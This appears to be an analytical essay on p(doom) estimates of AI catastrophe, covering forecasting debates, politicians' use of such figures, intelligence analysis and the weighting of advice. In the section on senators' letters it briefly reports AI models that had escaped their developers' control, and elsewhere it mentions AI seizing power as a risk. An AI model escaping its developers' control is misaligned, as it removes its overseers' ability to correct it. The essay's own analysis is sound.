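Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends giving probabilities to events that can happen only once. Most people would call it "very unlikely" that humans will reach Pluto by 2050, and would say the same of the Andromeda galaxy, though reaching Andromeda by then would require overturning known physics. Percentages can express this difference, which is mostly lost in words.

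Alexander's other example is Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters. If they say there is a 17% chance that a president will face impeachment, an oil trader who uses that estimate will make better decisions over time than one who picks a number at random. Anyone who objects to calling it a probability can give it another name, such as "shmrobability", and use it in the same way.

Alexander's argument is a good answer to people who say p(doom) is meaningless, but Narayanan and Kapoor aren't among them. They largely agree with him in principle, but say that forecasts of AI extinction in particular are unreliable. Samotsvety's 17% deserves trust because the team has forecast many similar political events, whereas AI extinction has no similar events to forecast.

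Alexander rejects the objection that we know too little about AI to give a number, because a probability doesn't measure how much its author knows. You should give heads a 50% probability on a fair coin, and also on a coin you know is biased if you don't know in which direction. Readers who want to know how much evidence supports a number can ask. That's fair, but it relies on readers to ask, and Khan's example shows how badly even a senior official can judge a number without help.

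Alexander goes too far when he says that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. By the same reasoning, that person would also have to give 50% to AI making everyone immortal and 50% to AI doing neither, for an impossible total of 150%. Alexander adds that nobody is in this position, because everyone knows, for example, that most technologies don't destroy the world. So his argument depends little on the 50% figure.

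Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus when she replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks forecasts are most useful when precedents are poor. Her best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. They had raised it to 45% by 28 January, the day President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The forecasters raised their estimate to 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February.

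A reader following the forecast would have been better prepared than one following the headlines. But this is a single success, picked after the outcome was known, and the forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border. Hickman argues more generally that a change in a forecast can be informative even if its level is wrong. If the same people doubled their estimate of AI risk in a month, an official would have good reason to ask why.

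Hickman also argues that giving numbers makes people accountable. In her example, someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, they would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. Hickman apparently didn't intend the inconsistency, but it supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the person had said only "very unlikely" and "more worried".

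### Whether swapping numbers starts a useful conversation

Harford accepts that some forecasts help people make decisions, but doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to start talking about AI. He describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't seriously consider whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Their forecast could have been accurate and still have led the company to build the wrong machines.

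Two officials could both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% while one is thinking of terrorists using AI to design a virus and the other of an AI system seizing power. These risks need quite different policies, but the officials may not notice the difference because their numbers match.

A forum post, *In partial defence of p(doom)*, defends a more modest use of the number, which is to help two people decide what to discuss. Its author would ask someone at a leading AI company for their p(doom). An answer below 1% suggests that the two should go over the basic arguments, while 80% suggests that they already agree about the danger and should talk about what to do. The author doesn't think the number is much use between people who both know the arguments. This seems about right, although an answer below 1% doesn't always mean that someone is uninformed. Many superforecasters in the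 2022 tournament gave answers that low after months of discussion.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has tried to work out his own view. His colleague Jacob Tsimerman announced just after winning the Fields Medal that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman later asked Gowers to advise a new institute. Gowers (2026) says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He had avoided the subject, partly because he feared he might come to believe the chance of extinction within five years was something like 30% and feel obliged to act on it.

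Gowers describes the debate as having layers. The first consists of arguments that occur to people immediately, the next of the standard replies, and so on. In January 2025 his main argument was from the first layer, that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now hopes that people who dismiss the risk for such reasons will at least look up the replies. He says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

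Harford wants this kind of conversation, and a person who goes through it will understand the risk much better than someone who has memorised ten p(doom) figures. It is less clear whether it brings people's views closer together, since the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration hardly changed their estimates after a median of 80 hours.

Shendruk is wrong, as a general rule, to reject even a large group's numbers on the grounds that averaging is "turning a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". If 100 people guess the weight of an ox, their errors mostly cancel out, and the average can be very good even though every guess was a hunch. The median forecast in the 2022 tournament also beat the typical individual's.

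But averaging can't remove errors that all the forecasters share, whether they are people or AI models. Nobody knows how large those errors are in forecasts of extinction from AI, so Shendruk could be right about this average.

### Three conclusions that people run together

Critics of p(doom) may be claiming that the number is poorly grounded, that it is useless for policy, or that the risk is small. These claims need different arguments, and someone can believe the first without believing the others.

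| Argument | Is the number poorly grounded? | Is it useless for policy? | Is the risk small? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past event resembles AI extinction | yes | partly | no support |
| Estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more | yes | partly | no support |
| Worried people are more likely to become forecasters | yes | partly | smaller than reported, perhaps |
| Officials misread percentages | no support | yes | no support |
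| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | no support | yes | no support |
| The scenarios are far-fetched | no support | no support | yes, if true |

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) accepts the first claim but not the third. He calls it "wildly irresponsible" for AI researchers to publish a figure like Hubinger's without evidence, because the public will assume an expert has calculated it. He also says AI "of course" poses serious risks and that researchers should warn people about them in words.

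Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* asks readers to imagine a room of cardiologists who see the same scans and disagree about whether a patient's chance of heart failure is 0.1% or 99%. The example is meant to make readers lose confidence in the cardiologists, and it does, but the disagreement would not reassure the patient.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is moving from "nobody knows" to "it will be fine". Cowen had written that no one can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, that extinction is one "distant possibility" among many, and that we should go ahead. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People would have no precedent or theory for what came next, but they wouldn't take that as a reason to relax.

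One could list a hundred things that aliens on an approaching starship might want and give each a 1% chance, but the answer would depend on how finely one divided the list. Alexander finds precedents just as arbitrary, since AI can count either as another invention or as a more intelligent species replacing its predecessor. The starship example shows that a lack of precedents can't make something safe. It doesn't show that AI is dangerous, since an approaching starship is much stranger than a new computer program.

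Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid this mistake, but they end by recommending that governments reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. In a comment under their essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know that. If the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it also seems too uncertain for anyone to say confidently that restrictions are unnecessary.

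They can partly answer this, because they could have good evidence that a policy raises or lowers risk without having a p(doom) of their own. You can know that seat belts make driving safer, for example, without knowing how dangerous driving is. They left that argument for a later essay. Calling a restriction "unnecessary" is harder to defend, because a restriction is unnecessary only if the risk without it is acceptably low.

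### Do low estimates meet the same standard?

Some sceptics do give numbers. A commenter on *AI might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in 10 million. They noted that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which works out at one in 100,000 per decade. None of those mammals built advanced AI, so this rate may be a poor guide to the risk from AI, even though it is calculated from past events and looks better grounded than Hubinger's 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor reject animal extinctions as a precedent for that sort of reason.

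*Red teaming existential risk from AI* says that, because humans have never gone extinct, any estimate "ought to start from zero". But anyone who makes an estimate will find that humans haven't gone extinct, however dangerous their situation. And under the usual rules for updating beliefs, no evidence could raise a starting probability of exactly zero.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained more of the reasoning behind a low estimate. They gave a 95% chance that powerful AI is possible this century, 65% that people build AI with goals before safety becomes easy, 20% that it turns out hostile, 50% that it could take over, and 15% that no friendly AI stops it. These multiply to about 0.9%. The reader then lowered this to around one in 10,000, mainly because the idea resembles the beliefs of doomsday cults and because detailed predictions about the distant future usually fail.

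Breaking the estimate into five steps makes it more useful than a bare "one in 10,000", because other people can dispute each step. But the steps are guesses too, and replacing the last three with 50%, 70% and 40% would raise the 0.9% to about 8.6%. The final reduction, by a factor of roughly 90, rests on rules of thumb that nobody has tested on a question like this, so it is at least as much of a hunch as any claim made by people who are worried about catastrophe.

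The psychologist Steven Pinker relies less on numbers. Robbins (2026) says in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that Pinker calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker also says that most AI doom scenarios are preposterous, such as one in which AI turns human bodies into paperclips. That is a claim about the size of the risk, and it needs its own support. Showing that one scenario is absurd removes only that scenario's share of the probability, and people who worry about AI don't usually claim to know how it would kill everyone.

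Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) replies by reviewing what Pinker has said about AI since 2019. In 2022, for example, Pinker doubted that larger models would learn to solve simple problems such as adding one trophy to two, and they soon did. This record is a fair test of a sceptic whose low estimate depends on AI staying limited, but a weaker test of one who expects very capable AI and thinks people will control it.

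In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker notes that Alexander has put the risk of extinction at both one in five and one in three. He also says Alexander hasn't given dates. That isn't quite right, because Alexander's 2024 essay gave 20% for the period before 2100.

Narayanan and Kapoor think it's fair to demand more of high estimates, because people use them to argue for limits on freedom. They therefore leave aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. This is a sensible rule about who has to justify a new law, but it doesn't make a low estimate any more likely to be true. Applying it here also means treating the choice to leave AI companies alone as harmless. If Hubinger is right, that choice exposes eight billion people to a danger they never agreed to, based on a belief in AI's safety that reasonable people can also reject.

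### Policies that don't depend on the number

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Protecting hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks is an obvious candidate, because criminals already attack them. Better monitoring for new diseases would help against natural epidemics as well as any caused by AI.

People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree on broad policy. According to Robbins, Alexander puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 25 to 30%. Pinker thinks such numbers are nonsense, but both want governments to regulate AI and neither wants a ban. They might agree much less about a specific bill, since regulation can mean anything from a reporting form to an international treaty.

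Hickman asks what range Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, and Englander asks whether the policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. Suppose a set of uncontroversial measures removes a tenth of the risk. A risk of 0.1% would fall to 0.09%, and most people would be satisfied. A risk of 20% would fall to 18%, and a government that stopped there would have done almost nothing about the main problem. So everyone can support the measures, but deciding whether they are enough requires a view about the size of the risk.

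Someone choosing between policies also needs to know how much each would change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't show. Gowers points out that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving would be more than eight million lives. That calculation doesn't depend on whether the total risk is 2% or 30%, but it does depend on the size of the reduction, which nobody has measured either.

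A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why it would be so hard to measure how much a policy would reduce the risk from AI. With asteroids, you can estimate the risk if people do nothing, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, the commenter argued, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them, and no one can say how much of that work would happen without any policy.

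Hickman is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor on forecasts of smaller, earlier events. She thinks exact p(doom) figures matter less to policymakers than identifying what would come before a catastrophe. They think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful if the questions measure something that matters outside a test. A government could use such forecasts to prepare rules that become stricter if, say, AI systems start carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own. It wouldn't have to settle on a p(doom) first, but it would be relying on warning signs appearing before a catastrophe.

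## How decision-makers receive and discount the numbers

Two American senators used Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for opposite purposes. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, cited it in September 2026 when he asked for a new Senate committee on AI. Bernie Moreno, a Republican, cited it in October in a letter accusing Dario Amodei of alarmism.

*Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, a press release from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, keeps the estimate's ten-year horizon. Gallego's letter then argues that Congress doesn't have to settle the experts' disagreements about probabilities before acting. He used the number to get attention, and his proposals didn't depend on whether it was 10% or 2%.

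Moreno's letter also quoted Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". According to *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026), Moreno asked how Amodei could invite Americans to invest in a product while warning that it might lead to their extinction. In Stan's account, Moreno treats both numbers as evidence about Amodei and doesn't argue that either is too high.

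### Letters, hearings and reactions

Other politicians left the probability out. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, introduced a video with a warning that AI could destroy humanity "within a decade", which he credited to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The text of *The Race to Stop an AI From Destroying Mankind* (Schiff, 2026) gives that timeframe but no probability. Senator Bernie Sanders had demanded a pause in AI development a month before Hubinger's post, so Hubinger's number can't have persuaded him. His letter to three company heads (Sanders, 2026) contains no probability either. It bases its case on AI models that had escaped their developers' control and on the companies' own promises to stop if that happened.

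Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September, with Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers. Outsiders can't check which numbers, if any, the senators heard.

Public hearings leave a better record. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told a Senate subcommittee there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate their own research by the end of 2028 (opening statement, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Quoting that 50% as a risk of catastrophe would attach it to a different event.

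At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, former insiders said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk was. Anthropic's chief executive had given a figure of 25% at an Axios event a year earlier. The company may have good reasons not to adopt that guess, but it gave the council less information than its chief executive had given Axios.

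Reactions to the September warnings varied widely. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress wanted urgent action, with proposals ranging from a compulsory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence. They included Republicans such as Anna Paulina Luna, who wanted a special session (BNN Bloomberg, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, 2026). When reporters asked President Trump whether he had concerns about extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any", and said he worried about losing to China. The European Commission called for global rules the same week (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings as a recurring panic, according to *AI extinction risk* (The Korea Daily, 2026). Trump later blamed "very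 negative forces" for exaggerating the warnings (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026).

These people were all responding to much the same posts, so their reactions must have depended mostly on what they already believed and wanted, and on whom they trusted. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI because it would save other members' staff from learning the subject.

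### The 2023 Senate forum

On 6 December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on the long-term risks of AI. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reported, citing people in the room, that he began by asking all the participants for their p(doom). One source called it "kind of surreal" and said that the answers varied widely and some people declined to give one.

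The story is probably true, but the public record only partly confirms it. Schumer told Axios that the topic had come up, and he wouldn't give a number of his own. The question isn't in his prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023), in which he promised a discussion in "concrete and sober terms".

You would expect scattered answers from that guest list. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, names the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction for two decades, and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that opposes most AI regulation. If Schumer used the term as Axios defined it, the probability that general AI is "disastrous for humanity", he also gave participants no date and no definition of disaster. He told reporters afterwards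 that some of them were less alarmed than he had expected. This suggests he learned something about the participants, which may have been why he asked.

### Official reports and risk registers

Governments' formal documents handle probability more cautiously than senators do. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, gives no overall probability of catastrophe of its own. Scribner cites its judgement that today's systems can't make humanity lose control. Hubinger could agree, since he worries about later systems.

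Britain's 2023 National Risk Register sorts sudden emergencies into five bands of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%, over two years for attacks and five years for accidents and natural disasters. But it lists AI among "chronic" risks, which it describes but does not score.

Estimates of AI risk differ enough to fall in different bands of the register. A 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 5.1% over five years, which would just reach the second-highest band of 5 to 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 0.3% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2030, which would fall in the second-lowest band.

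The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to requiring a probability. Companies that sign it promise to estimate the likelihood and severity of certain harms from their most advanced models, including loss of control. They don't have to use numbers, so a company can comply by writing "unlikely". Each estimate also covers only one company's model, whereas p(doom) covers any AI that anyone might build.

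### How far people move towards advice

Research on how people discount others' estimates comes from areas such as history quizzes and military operations. None of the studies described here concerns AI catastrophe.

Psychologists measure the "weight of advice", which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards an adviser's. Suppose you guess that the Suez Canal opened in 1850, hear someone else say 1880, and settle on 1859. You have moved 9 of the 30 years, so the weight is 30%. In experiments of this kind in 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found that people gave their own opinion more weight than the adviser's, and that advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

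In studies of how people use advice, the average weight they give it is often about 30%, but this average can mislead. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that it partly comes from mixing people who ignore the advice with people who move at least halfway toward it. Yaniv found in later work that people also give less weight to advice that is further from their first opinion. The anonymous House Democrat's reaction to Coxon fits that pattern.

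Discounting an adviser's answers in a quiz usually makes people less accurate, because the adviser is on average about as good as they are. It is much harder to tell whether an official who mostly ignores Hubinger's estimate is making the same mistake, since nobody knows how accurate either of them is.

### Words or numbers

Intelligence agencies have long worried that numbers make a guess look like a measurement, a complaint critics also make about p(doom). In a 2015 memorandum, the US Defense Intelligence Agency said it "does not condone" percentages for expressing likelihood. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this worry in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and 3,017 members of the public recruited online.

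In the first experiment, people read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or aid mission. A random half saw the risks in words and the rest saw percentages. In one version of the rescue, it was "likely" (65%) that the hostages were in a certain compound, and "very likely" (80%) that soldiers could bring them out alive if they were there. Participants rated their support for the mission, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

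Percentages tended to make people less keen to act, the opposite of what we would expect if they created false confidence. Among 199 officials who read only that version of the rescue, average support for it was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Members of the public were also less supportive of the rescue when they saw numbers.

Among officials, the clear effect comes from one version of the hostage rescue. The other 208 officials read all three scenarios, and the numbers barely changed their overall support (a drop of 0.10 points, easily due to chance). Friedman and colleagues don't know what caused the effect in the hostage rescue, but percentages may have let people do the arithmetic. A 65% chance multiplied by an 80% chance is 52%, so the rescue's odds were little better than even, which "likely" and "very likely" don't convey.

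The second experiment tested people who make estimates instead of reading them. Participants used either percentages or seven set phrases to give the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores about 14% worse than those who used phrases, because their estimates were too close to 0 and 100%. The least accurate people accounted for most of this gap, and the difference was not significant in the more accurate half of the sample. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, later studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

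Readers didn't become reckless when they saw numbers, though some writers became overconfident when they used them. It's unclear whether either result holds for AI catastrophe, where the probabilities are much smaller and the outcome much worse than in any of these scenarios.

Words can hide large differences between small probabilities. The seven phrases in the experiment divided the scale into equal parts, so "remote" covered 0 to 14%. On that scale, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 and the AI experts' 3% would both be "remote", although the second is about eight times the first. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that readers understood the official phrases of American and British intelligence and the UN's climate panel less well than phrases researchers had chosen by studying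 how people use such words. But a short list has room for only one or two phrases below 10%.

### Likelihood and confidence

American intelligence analysts state how likely an event is separately from how much confidence they have in the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement. Their official standards forbid them to put both in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The same rule would help anyone who reports a p(doom).

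You might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a foreign minister you've never heard of resigning this year, with high confidence for the coin and low confidence for the minister. A single newspaper article could move your estimate for the minister to 90%, but hardly anything you could read would change your estimate for the coin.

Friedman and colleagues recall that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, public officials gave the impression of having reliable intelligence that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction. That judgement relied on circumstantial evidence and questionable informants. If officials had said "probably, with low confidence", they might have found it harder to justify a war, even if they still thought the weapons probably existed.

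Hinton came close to this format when he gave a likelihood of 10 to 20% and called it a wild guess, but some reports included only the likelihood.

Low confidence in an estimate of 10% is a reason to give it less weight and to spend more on investigating the risk, but not to treat it as nearly zero.

### Why intelligence agencies ignored their own forecasts

Even forecasts with a good track record may not influence anyone. One American intelligence programme, which ran from 2010 to 2015, discovered Tetlock's superforecasters. From 2010 to 2020, American intelligence agencies also ran a prediction market on their classified network, where about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, trading points instead of money. Yet one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market.

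Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals about this. They sorted the answers into five explanations:

| Obstacle | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
| Decision-makers weren't interested in numerical probabilities | 56% |
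| People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The systems were hard to use | 8% |
| People didn't understand the method | 8% |

With 25 interviewees, 60% is 15 people and 8% is two. The interviewers also drew these figures from answers about how to make new forecasting projects permanent, which is a slightly different question from why the old ones failed. The top three obstacles are far enough ahead of the others that this probably doesn't matter much, but the order of those three could easily be different in another sample.

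One interviewee, an analyst, had thought the market was for colleagues "who were bored" and had no actual job. Another suspected middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. A third said most important decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%.

The agencies may also have had better reasons. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (2019) disputes the evidence that the market beat ordinary intelligence reports. Participation was voluntary, so the market may have attracted people who were already good at forecasting. Participants could also revise their forecasts, while analysts often write a report to a deadline and cannot update it afterwards.

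Interviewees said a forecast should come with information about how the method worked, how many people took part and who they were, how accurate earlier forecasts had been, and the reasons for the forecast. AI catastrophe forecasts can include most of this, but not a track record of accuracy.

Officials may respond more readily to events than to forecasts, however good the forecasts are. One interviewee thought agencies adopt new methods only after "a real big mess" such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, more than 70% of the foreign policy experts surveyed said that a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change in how governments manage AI.

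### Working out a discount

An official who partly accepts someone else's probability has to decide how far to change her own. Suppose she thinks the risk of some AI catastrophe in the next ten years is 0.5%, hears a researcher say 10%, and gives the researcher's estimate a weight of 30%.

One method uses odds. A probability of 0.5% is odds of 1 to 199, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which are about 22 times as high. Giving the report a 30% weight means multiplying her own odds by 22 to the power of 0.3, or about 2.5. Her new odds are 2.5 to 199, a probability of about 1.3%. Statisticians describe this as moving 30% of the way on the log-odds scale:

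new log-odds = 0.7 × her own log-odds + 0.3 × the researcher's log-odds

She could instead take an ordinary weighted average of the percentages, 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 10%, which is 3.35%. High numbers move the ordinary average much more than low ones do. If the researcher had said 0.01%, a fiftieth of her own estimate, the ordinary average would have lowered her estimate only from 0.5% to 0.35%, while averaging on the log-odds scale would have lowered it to 0.15%.

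Averaging on the log-odds scale suits someone who sees the two estimates as rough readings of the same evidence, each likely to be too high or too low by some factor. The ordinary average is right for someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the researcher has understood the problem and the risk is 10%, and a 70% chance that her own estimate is correct. People who disagree about AI often disagree about who has understood the problem, so she should calculate both averages before relying on 1.3%.

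### Setting the weight

The weight should depend on how wrong each estimate is likely to be. If *V* is the average squared error of an estimate on the log-odds scale, and the errors are independent and have no known bias, the best weight for the report is:

weight = *V*(own) / (*V*(own) + *V*(report))

Suppose the official's *V* is 3, which means her odds are typically off by a factor of about 6. The researcher's *V* is 7, which means his or her odds are typically off by a factor of about 14. The weight is then 3 / (3 + 7), or 30%. These values are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI catastrophe.

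A track record is evidence about *V*(report). If the researcher had a record on similar questions that justified halving *V*(report) to 3.5, the weight would rise to 46%. But a record on other kinds of questions may justify no change, and in the 2022 tournament there was almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

Depth also reduces *V*(report). Averaging the estimates of ten researchers cuts *V* to a tenth of one researcher's if their errors are independent, but by less if they share errors, as with the AI models. The table shows the official's resulting estimate on the log-odds scale in each case.

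| Who gives the 10% | Weight | Official's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 30% | 1.3% |
| One researcher with half the usual squared error | 46% | 2.1% |
| Ten people repeating one researcher | 30% | 1.3% |
| Ten researchers, errors correlated at 0.8 | 34% | 1.4% |
| Ten researchers, errors correlated at 0.5 | 44% | 1.9% |
| Ten researchers, independent errors | 81% | 5.8% |

Repetition is hard to ignore in practice. If the official moves her estimate 30% of the way towards the reported number each time she sees it, after ten encounters her original estimate keeps only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of its weight, and she believes the risk is 9.2%. In September 2026 she could have read Hubinger's figure in Constantin's article, then in BNN Bloomberg's and Gallego's press release, and learned nothing new from the second and third.

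Hinton's remark that 10% was "not unreasonable" is some evidence for the figure, since he could have called it absurd. But he was reacting to a number someone else had chosen, and he might have accepted 5% or 20% as readily, so his remark shouldn't count as a second independent estimate of 10%.

The official also has to consider how she came to hear the number. If journalists mostly quote researchers with high estimates, she should expect the estimates she hears to be too high, and lower them before weighting them.

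### When the discount changes the decision

Whether 1.3% is high enough to act on depends on the action. Suppose a measure costs *C* and would remove a share *r* of the risk of a disaster that would cause a loss of *L*. If the disaster has probability *p*, the measure saves *p* × *r* × *L* on average, so it is worth its cost when:

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The cost, the loss and the probability have to refer to the same event and the same period. An estimate of extinction over ten years, for example, can't go straight into a calculation about next year's cyberattacks.

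If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, a $20 billion measure that removes a tenth of the risk over the next ten years breaks even when the probability of the disaster in that period is 2% (20 / (0.1 × 10,000), with amounts in billions of dollars). A $2 billion measure that reduces the risk by the same amount breaks even at 0.2%.

| Estimate of the risk | Is the $20 billion measure worth it? | Is the $2 billion measure worth it? |
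|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (the official's first estimate) | no | yes |
| 1.3% (discounted on the log-odds scale) | no | yes |
| 3.35% (ordinary weighted average) | yes | yes |
| 10% (the researcher's estimate) | yes | yes |

The official would fund the $20 billion measure if she accepted the researcher's 10%, but not if she discounted it to 1.3%. Even the choice between the two ways of averaging changes whether she would fund it. The $2 billion measure is worthwhile in every row, so she can approve it without deciding how far to trust the researcher.

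The interviewee who saw little difference between 20% and 40% was right about any decision whose break-even point is outside that range. The raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 may have been an example. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, and other analysts put it at 40%. President Obama, who later called it a "55-45 situation", ordered the raid. If he would also have ordered it at 40%, resolving the analysts' disagreement would not have changed his decision.

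Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from well under 1% to far above 10%, and for many decisions, the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile falls within that range. A Senate committee costs so little that almost any estimate would justify it if it helped at all, which may be why Gallego could set the probabilities aside. An official considering a long pause in AI development, which would cost a great deal, would have to decide how much weight to give Hubinger's estimate.

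She also needs a value for *r*, which may be even harder to estimate than *p*. If the $2 billion measure removed 0.5% of the risk instead of 10%, its break-even probability would rise from 0.2% to 4%. The measure would then be worth its cost at the researcher's 10% but not at her discounted 1.3%.

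## What information should accompany a reported probability

An official can't decide how much weight to give someone's 10% estimate without knowing where it came from, and news reports often leave that out. Pollsters, climate scientists and people who study expert judgement have dealt with the same problem for decades. Their rules about what to publish alongside a number cover most of what a reader of AI forecasts needs.

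### What pollsters have to disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) is a professional body for pollsters and survey researchers. Its *Disclosure Standards*, revised in June 2026, list twelve things that researchers must publish with their results. These include who paid for the work, the exact wording of the questions, the dates of the survey, the number of participants, how the researchers recruited them, and whether they paid them.

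The rule about wording covers anything respondents saw before answering that might have influenced them. For example, anyone who published the very low estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment on percentages and odds would also have to publish the lightning example.

The response rate isn't among the twelve items. If pollsters don't have the numbers needed to calculate it on hand, they can take up to 30 days to answer a request, and by then most news stories are forgotten. Surveys about AI extinction should give the response rate immediately because, unlike election polls, they can't be checked against a result later.

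AAPOR also restricts the use of margins of error, which are designed for random samples. Researchers who recruit people in other ways must either explain and justify the model behind any margin they give or say that they aren't giving one. This rule usually applies to expert panels, though their organisers can still report how much the experts disagreed.

The twelfth item, which wasn't on the 2021 checklist, concerns AI. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) require researchers who mix AI-generated answers with human ones to say so and describe how they produced the AI answers. A newspaper quoting the Forecasting Research Institute's automated forecasts should likewise call them AI forecasts, name the models and give the date of the run. The launch figures all came from the Institute's run on 10 September 2026.

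Two of AAPOR's principles would be especially useful for p(doom): researchers who don't know a required detail about how they recruited people must say so, and anyone unwilling to disclose their methods shouldn't publish the results. AAPOR lets a short summary refer readers to a full account elsewhere, so a newspaper wouldn't have to print all twelve items. But the code is about opinions, not predictions, and doesn't require researchers to say how anyone will judge whether a forecast came true or how accurate earlier forecasts were.

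### Likelihood and confidence in climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, reports how likely something is separately from how confident its authors are, as American intelligence analysts do. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. Confidence is rated on a five-level scale from very low to very high, not as a probability. The rating depends on how much good evidence there is and how well that evidence agrees.

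The IPCC's guidance lets authors give a likelihood without a confidence level only if their confidence is high or very high. By that convention, a newspaper that prints "a 10% chance" with no comment implies that the evidence for 10% is strong. But people who give such numbers often mean nearly the opposite. According to Axios, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab.

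Forecasts of AI catastrophe would score badly on both parts of the IPCC's test, because there is little direct evidence and AI experts and superforecasters disagree widely. "Low confidence" would be a fair label for them.

### Testing the experts first

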